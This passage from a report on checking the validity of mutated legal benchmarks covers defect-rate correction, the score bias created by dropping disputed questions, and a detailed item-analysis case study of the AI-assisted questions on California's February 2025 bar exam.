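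An imperfect check gives a biased estimate of e, which the owner can correct before calculating the bounds. If the check flags a share f of the questions, catches a share t of the defective ones and wrongly flags a share u of the sound ones, then

e = (f − u) / (t − u).

Zhou and colleagues used this correction for BIRD. For example, if a check flags 20 percent of the questions in a legal set, catches 70 percent of defects and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound questions, the true defect rate is about 17 percent.

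Contradictory labels within a set also limit the highest possible score, and finding them requires no expert judgment. Xiao and Cai found 60 groups of identical items with conflicting labels in the test portion of PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark on whether actions break a written policy. A model that always gives the same answer to the same item must disagree with at least 61 of the 11,545 labels, so it can't score more than about 99.5 percent. The conflicts don't show which label in each group is wrong. A team could check mutated legal questions for the same problem, since several rewrites of one original may be almost identical.

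### How dropping disputed questions changes the test

Dropping questions can raise scores even if the questions were sound. Suppose a set has 800 questions on fixed rules, such as deadlines, and 200 on vaguer standards, such as whether a pay cut was reasonable. A model that gets 95 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second right scores 90 percent overall. If lawyers disagree about half of the questions on standards and the team drops those 100, the score rises to 92.2 percent, even if the model did no worse on them than on the other 100. The remaining questions also provide less evidence about the model's legal judgment.

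Some published sets have changed in this way. *MUCH* (2025), a benchmark for detecting false claims in model answers, left out samples with ambiguous claims. The excluded samples averaged 5.30 claims, compared with 4.26 in those it kept. Epoch AI calls SWE-bench Verified a "somewhat biased subset" of real programming, because its makers chose clearly written problems.

The repair of Humanity's Last Exam may be the most relevant warning for law. Zhai and colleagues focused on mathematics, natural science, medicine and computer science, where experts can settle the answers more easily. Among the questions that failed the first review, the reviewers judged the wording valid in more than 92 percent of those on mathematics and medicine, but in less than 30 percent of those on the humanities and social sciences. They judged most of the rest of that second group uncertain rather than wrong. A legal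 benchmark that dropped every uncertain question could end up mostly testing dates and thresholds.

Filtering doesn't have to make a test easier. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a dataset for testing AI judges, model-based filtering raised agreement on the labels, but people's average confidence in their own answers rose only from 1.49 to 1.51 on a scale from 0 to 2. A legal team could check its own filtering by comparing the areas of law, question types and difficulty before and after it drops questions. It could also publish the disputed questions separately, as Zhai and colleagues did, with a note on the expertise needed to settle each one.

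Dropping questions based on an automated audit needs particular care. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Bianchi and colleagues used an AI agent to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it reported major issues in 25.7 percent of them. Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9 percent and changed the order of some models. But when the researchers checked 56 of the major findings by hand, only 73 percent were fully correct, or 91 percent counting partial matches. Removing hard but sound tasks also raises scores, so higher scores do not prove that the flagged tasks were defective.

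### When to reject the whole set

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified because of flawed tasks and contamination, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July, as The Stack reports in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249.

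A high score is no evidence that a set is valid. Scores on the replacement had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks out of 731. A score of 80.3 percent means about 587 passes, so the best model must have passed at least 105 of the 249 broken tasks, or 42 percent. Some tests were so weak that they accepted incomplete work. A replacement therefore needs its own review before anyone adopts it.

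A team should choose the largest acceptable error rate for a mutated legal set before seeing any scores, because afterwards it may be tempted to choose one that saves the result. Suppose the team wants to treat a 10-point drop from 90 percent as evidence of memorisation. Defects in 14 percent of the questions could lower the score by up to 12.6 points, so the set would fail. Defects in 3 percent could lower it by at most 2.7 points, so the set would pass. The team should use the upper end of the confidence interval for the error rate, because a small sample can make a bad set look acceptable.

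A set that fails may still have usable parts. For example, half of its questions might have extra options and a defect rate of 14 percent, while the other half have a different change and a rate of 3 percent. Rejecting only the questions with extra options would lower the overall rate from 8.5 percent to 3 percent. If the defects instead come from the original questions, the team should remove each faulty original and all its variants. Rejecting the whole set makes sense when the defects are spread across every kind of mutation and the lawyers can't find them without reading every question, or when the remaining questions no longer cover the law the benchmark was meant to test.

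## The California bar exam of February 2025

In February 2025, 4,231 people took the California bar exam. ChatGPT had helped draft 29 of its 200 multiple-choice questions. Legal experts had reviewed the questions beforehand, so the candidates' answers offer an independent check on that review.

The questions were new, not mutated, so the reviewers had no originals to compare them with and could not judge whether a change had preserved a question's intent. Very easy questions are also a problem for the bar exam, which has to separate competent candidates from incompetent ones, but they may not be a problem for a benchmark. As with mutated questions, the reviewers still had to confirm that each key was right and each distractor wrong.

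### Why a testing consultancy wrote questions

California used to buy its multiple-choice questions from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which does not allow remote exams. The State Bar of California, which runs the exam, wanted to save money by offering it remotely. In August 2024, it hired the test-preparation company Kaplan to write new questions. That left six months for writing and checking, while the NCBE may take up to three years, according to the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026).

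Kaplan could reuse questions from the State Bar's exam for first-year law students, which covers contracts, torts and criminal law, but those questions left out criminal procedure, such as the limits on police searches, and covered negligence only in part. The State Bar had not listed the required topics in Kaplan's contract, and its staff noticed the gap only in October. They assumed Kaplan had no time to fill it and turned to ACS Ventures, a consultancy that already analysed the exam's results. ACS had also written 14 questions with ChatGPT for a trial exam in November, and 11 of these appeared on the February exam.

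At the Lectern's *AI, the bar exam, and the Supreme Court* (2025) reports that the California Supreme Court, which has the final say over who may practise law, learned of the AI use from a press release. The court demanded an explanation, which the State Bar of California gave in its petition, *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*. ACS wrote prompts for the missing topics, ran them through ChatGPT and edited the results into a standard structure, but did not check whether the law was right.

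Kaplan's contract, which appears in the State Bar of California's *Appendix of Exhibits in Support of Request*, required people to conceive and write the questions and limited AI to minor contributions. The auditor found no terms on AI in ACS's contract.

### What the reviewers checked

Panels drawn from a pool of 17 people, mostly law school staff and recently licensed lawyers, discussed the questions without knowing who had written them. They checked that each question had the right topic and level, was free of bias, and was technically accurate, meaning that the facts and the answer were correct and the distractors were plausible but wrong. These criteria directly cover a wrong answer key and a second correct option. No criterion specifically covers a missing premise, though a panel could have treated it as a fault in the facts.

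A single subject-matter expert then checked each question's answer key and topic and edited the text. The NCBE employs 14 such experts, two for each subject.

The California State Auditor found flaws throughout this process. The State Bar had no written qualifications for panellists and recruited many of them through staff contacts. Its one expert had to cover seven subjects in eight batches, under heavy time pressure. The expert's first review also did not include 23 questions from the November trial. The State Bar later left these unedited to compare their results across the two exams. Candidates had tried only 35 of the 200 questions before the exam.

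Twelve days before the exam, the expert read all 200 questions and found 60 with minor wording or grammar errors and six with possible legal errors. The State Bar corrected none of them because it had already printed the exam and uploaded it to the testing platform. In its petition, the State Bar told the court that an expert had reviewed every question before the exam, but this final reading was the only expert review the 23 trial questions received.

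Axios' *California bar exam's AI scandal sets stage for high-stakes retake* (2025) reports that the State Bar's director acknowledged a lack of copy-editing and learned of some typos from Reddit. The auditor lists a staff check of grammar and style, but that check evidently missed many errors.

### Judging a question by its answers

Item analysis uses candidates' answers to judge the questions. A question's difficulty, p, is the share of candidates who answer it correctly, so a higher value means an easier question. Its discrimination, d, is the correlation between answering it correctly and the total score:

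d = ((M₁ − M₀) / s) × √(p(1 − p)).

Here M₁ is the average total score of the candidates who got the question right, M₀ is the average for those who got it wrong, and s is the standard deviation of all total scores. Suppose these averages are 124 and 114, s is 20 and p is 0.64. Then d = 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.24.

A negative d means weaker candidates did better on the question than stronger ones. A common reason is that the key is wrong and the stronger candidates chose the correct option. ACS aimed for a difficulty between 0.30 and 0.80, a discrimination above 0.10, and at least three options that each attracted 5 percent of candidates.

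The petition gives detailed results for some questions, including these four.

| Question | Chose the key | Chose the most popular other option | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law, ACS | 34% | 50% | −0.15 |
| Criminal law, ACS | 18% | 56% | 0.14 |
| Criminal law, ACS | 96% | 2% | 0.18 |
| Real property, Kaplan | 8% | 68% | −0.12 |

Most candidates missed the key on the first and second questions. On the first, candidates who chose the key had lower average total scores than those who did not, so a lawyer should check whether the more popular option is correct. On the second, the few who chose the key tended to be strong candidates, which suggests that the question was hard but its key was sound. ACS removed the first question from scoring and kept the second.

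With about 4,000 candidates, the sampling error of d is about 0.016 (1/√4,000). A value of −0.15 is therefore not due to chance, though −0.01 could be.

### The three sources compared

The California State Auditor's table *Questions ACS Ventures Developed Exhibited Performance Issues at a Disproportionately Higher Rate* (2026) compares the exam's three sources of questions. The version below adds counts from the petition to the last two rows.

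| | ACS, with AI | Kaplan | First-year exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on the exam | 29 | 117 | 54 |
| With performance issues | 13 (45%) | 19 (16%) | 8 (15%) |
| Removed from scoring | 6 (21%) | 17 (15%) | 6 (11%) |
| Removed for negative discrimination | 6 (21%) | 9 (8%) | 2 (4%) |

The number of performance issues depends on the limits ACS applied. The petition lists results for all 29 of ACS's questions, and 20 of them miss at least one of the targets. ACS flagged only 13, so it must have used looser limits in practice.

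Removal from scoring is also an imperfect measure of quality, because the State Bar had always planned to leave 25 questions unscored. After removing the 17 with negative discrimination, ACS removed eight more to reach that number, including a contracts question that met every target. Four others were then removed because the subject-matter expert had doubted their legal accuracy.

Negative discrimination is the most informative of the three measures, and it shows a wider gap between ACS and the other sources than the removal rates do. One of Kaplan's nine cases was apparently a technical failure that kept most candidates from answering.

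### Why the AI-assisted questions did worse

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even with only 29 questions. If the 40 flagged questions had fallen at random among the 200, the chance of ACS having 13 or more of them would be less than 0.1 percent. For negative discrimination, the chance of six or more is about 2 percent. The size of the gap is much less certain, because 13 out of 29 is compatible with an underlying rate from 28 to 62 percent. That range is probably too narrow, since 21 of the 29 questions came from two subjects.

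Those subjects were criminal law and torts. Candidates did not find ACS's questions harder overall. On average, 65 percent answered an ACS question correctly, compared with 63 percent for Kaplan and 60 percent for the first-year exam. ACS may still have had harder topics, which a comparison within each subject helps to check.

| Subject | ACS questions flagged | Other questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
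| Criminal law and procedure | 8 of 14 | 1 of 15 |
| Torts | 4 of 7 | 7 of 21 |
| The other five subjects | 1 of 8 | 19 of 135 |

The Daily Journal's *AI-generated exam questions caused disproportionate problems, State Bar says* (2025) reports different criminal-law figures, with eight of 10 questions flagged. Those 10 are the questions ACS kept for scoring, out of 14 it had written.

The gap is very large in criminal law and modest in torts. In the other subjects, ACS's questions did about as well as the rest. The gap is therefore hard to attribute to subject alone, but the topics within a subject may still matter. ACS was covering criminal procedure topics that the first-year exam did not, and there is no matched set of questions by lawyers on the same topics.

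The rushed review affected every source, so it cannot explain the gap by itself. It may have hurt ACS's questions more because they had received less attention earlier. Kaplan's lawyers had edited their questions in several rounds before the panels saw them, and revised them again afterwards. No lawyer had checked ACS's drafts before the panels did. On the other hand, the selection of questions should have favoured ACS, because 11 of its 29 (38 percent) were among the best performers in the November trial, compared with 24 of Kaplan's 117 (21 percent) and none from the first-year exam.

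The remaining explanations are the AI and its users' lack of legal training. The exam results cannot separate the two, because both apply to every ACS question. Separating them would require other questions, such as ones that lawyers drafted with ChatGPT. The law school dean Andrew Perlman says in Fortune's *California Bar admits it used AI to write questions* (2025) that AI can be useful for developing questions as long as subject experts vet the output carefully. At ACS, that vetting came after the drafting and under severe time pressure, which seems at least as likely a cause as the AI itself. The exam is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable than the ones ACS could use.

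The AI-assisted questions show no sign of misstating the law more often than the others. The expert suspected legal errors in six questions, four from Kaplan and two from the first-year exam. None were among ACS's 29 AI-assisted questions, but this is weak evidence in their favour, since an even spread would have put fewer than one there. The case against the AI-assisted questions therefore rests on how candidates answered them.

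### How much the review missed

The auditor traced the 29 unscored questions back through the review.

| Stage | Result for the questions later removed |
|---|---|
| Panels | Found issues in 17 of 29 |
| Expert's first review | Approved all 25 that the expert saw, after edits |
| State Bar staff | Approved all 29 |
| Expert's final review | 16 acceptable, 7 with minor errors, 6 with possible legal errors |

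The auditor argues that the process should have caught nearly all the questions with problems, including those that were too hard for a new lawyer. That standard is demanding because a lawyer can check an answer key against a statute but cannot easily tell from reading a question which option will attract weaker candidates. The 29 questions also include some that ACS removed mainly to reach its target number.

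The panels found issues in 59 percent of the removed questions, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they objected to the 171 questions that stayed. If the rate was the same, their verdicts would not distinguish the two groups. The auditor reports only a "limited correlation" between the review and the removals, and rates the reliability of the State Bar's tracking data as undetermined. Later edits complicate the comparison further, because the candidates did not always see the version that the panels had judged.

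The 23 questions that skipped the expert's first review had done well in the November trial, but two of them were among the six with possible legal errors. The other four were among the 177 questions the expert had already reviewed once. These numbers are too small to show that the first review made the difference, but they do show that questions with good trial results still need a legal check.

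### The conflict-of-interest charge

ACS led the panels, wrote some of the questions, analysed the answers, and recommended which questions to score and what the passing score should be. In the ABA Journal's *Some of California's troubled bar exam was drafted by nonlawyers*, the law school dean Martin Pritikin says the company had an obvious incentive "to paint a rosy picture" of an exam it had helped write. Mary Basick, an assistant dean at another law school, calls the arrangement an actual conflict of interest.

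According to GovTech, the State Bar replied that validation is "not a subjective" process and that the same statistical parameters apply whatever a question's source. The results partly support this defence. In ACS's own analysis, its questions looked the worst of the three groups, and ACS removed all six that had negative discrimination. The panels also did not know which questions were ACS's.

But some of ACS's decisions did involve judgment. To reach 175 questions, it removed eight more, none of them its own, while keeping seven of its own that had been flagged. In criminal law, it dropped a first-year question with a discrimination of 0.04 and kept one of its own at 0.03. The difference is trivial, and the need to cover certain topics may explain the choice. Still, a company judging its own questions cannot easily show that its interest played no part.

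The auditor criticized ACS's overlapping roles for creating the appearance of influence, but did not find that ACS had manipulated the results. The State Bar agreed to separate such roles if it develops its own exam again. A benchmark team faces the same problem if the people who generate the mutated questions also decide which defects count.

### Which defects the answers reveal

Item analysis finds a wrong key more reliably than it finds a second correct option or a missing premise. Suppose half the candidates are strong and half are weak, and discrimination is the correlation between choosing the key and being in the strong half. The shares below are invented.

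| Question | Strong candidates who choose the key | Weak candidates who choose the key | Difficulty | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Wrong key | 10% | 30% | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| Second correct option, as popular as the key | 40% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Missing premise that candidates fill in as the author did | 80% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.41 |

Response statistics can reveal a wrong key when strong candidates avoid it. But if most candidates have learned the same outdated rule, they will choose an outdated key, and the question's statistics will look normal. This may have happened with one of Kaplan's criminal-law questions. The expert doubted its legal accuracy, yet 90 percent of candidates chose the key and the question's discrimination was 0.20. All six questions the expert doubted had positive discrimination, so a rule that removes only questions with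 negative discrimination would have kept them all.

A second correct option halves the discrimination in this example, but the question still meets ACS's targets. The exam seems to have included a real case, a Kaplan contracts question that the expert doubted. On that question, 22 percent of candidates chose A and 40 percent chose C, and the reported share of correct answers was 62 percent, so ACS apparently gave credit for both. The question's discrimination was 0.11, just above the target.

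The State Bar of California told the court that even questions with several correct options do not harm the exam's reliability. Reliability here means how consistently the questions rank candidates, on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose from 0.87 to 0.89 after the 29 questions were removed. A test can rank candidates consistently and still deny credit for a legally correct answer.

A missing premise lowers a question's discrimination only if strong candidates make different assumptions. If they all make the author's assumption, the gap doesn't show in their answers. Candidates also have no place to report it on a multiple-choice exam, though some complained afterwards about typos and multiple correct answers. Reviewers are more likely to expose a missing premise if they write down their assumptions as they solve a question.

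A benchmark maker could run the same analysis with AI models as the candidates, but would usually have too few of them. With 20 models, the sampling error of the discrimination d is about 0.22, so even the worst value on the California exam, −0.16, could easily be due to chance. Models may also have memorised the original questions, a problem the bar exam did not have. If a mutation changes the answer but nobody updates the key, the strongest models may choose the old answer from memory more often than weaker ones do, which would give the wrong key a positive discrimination.
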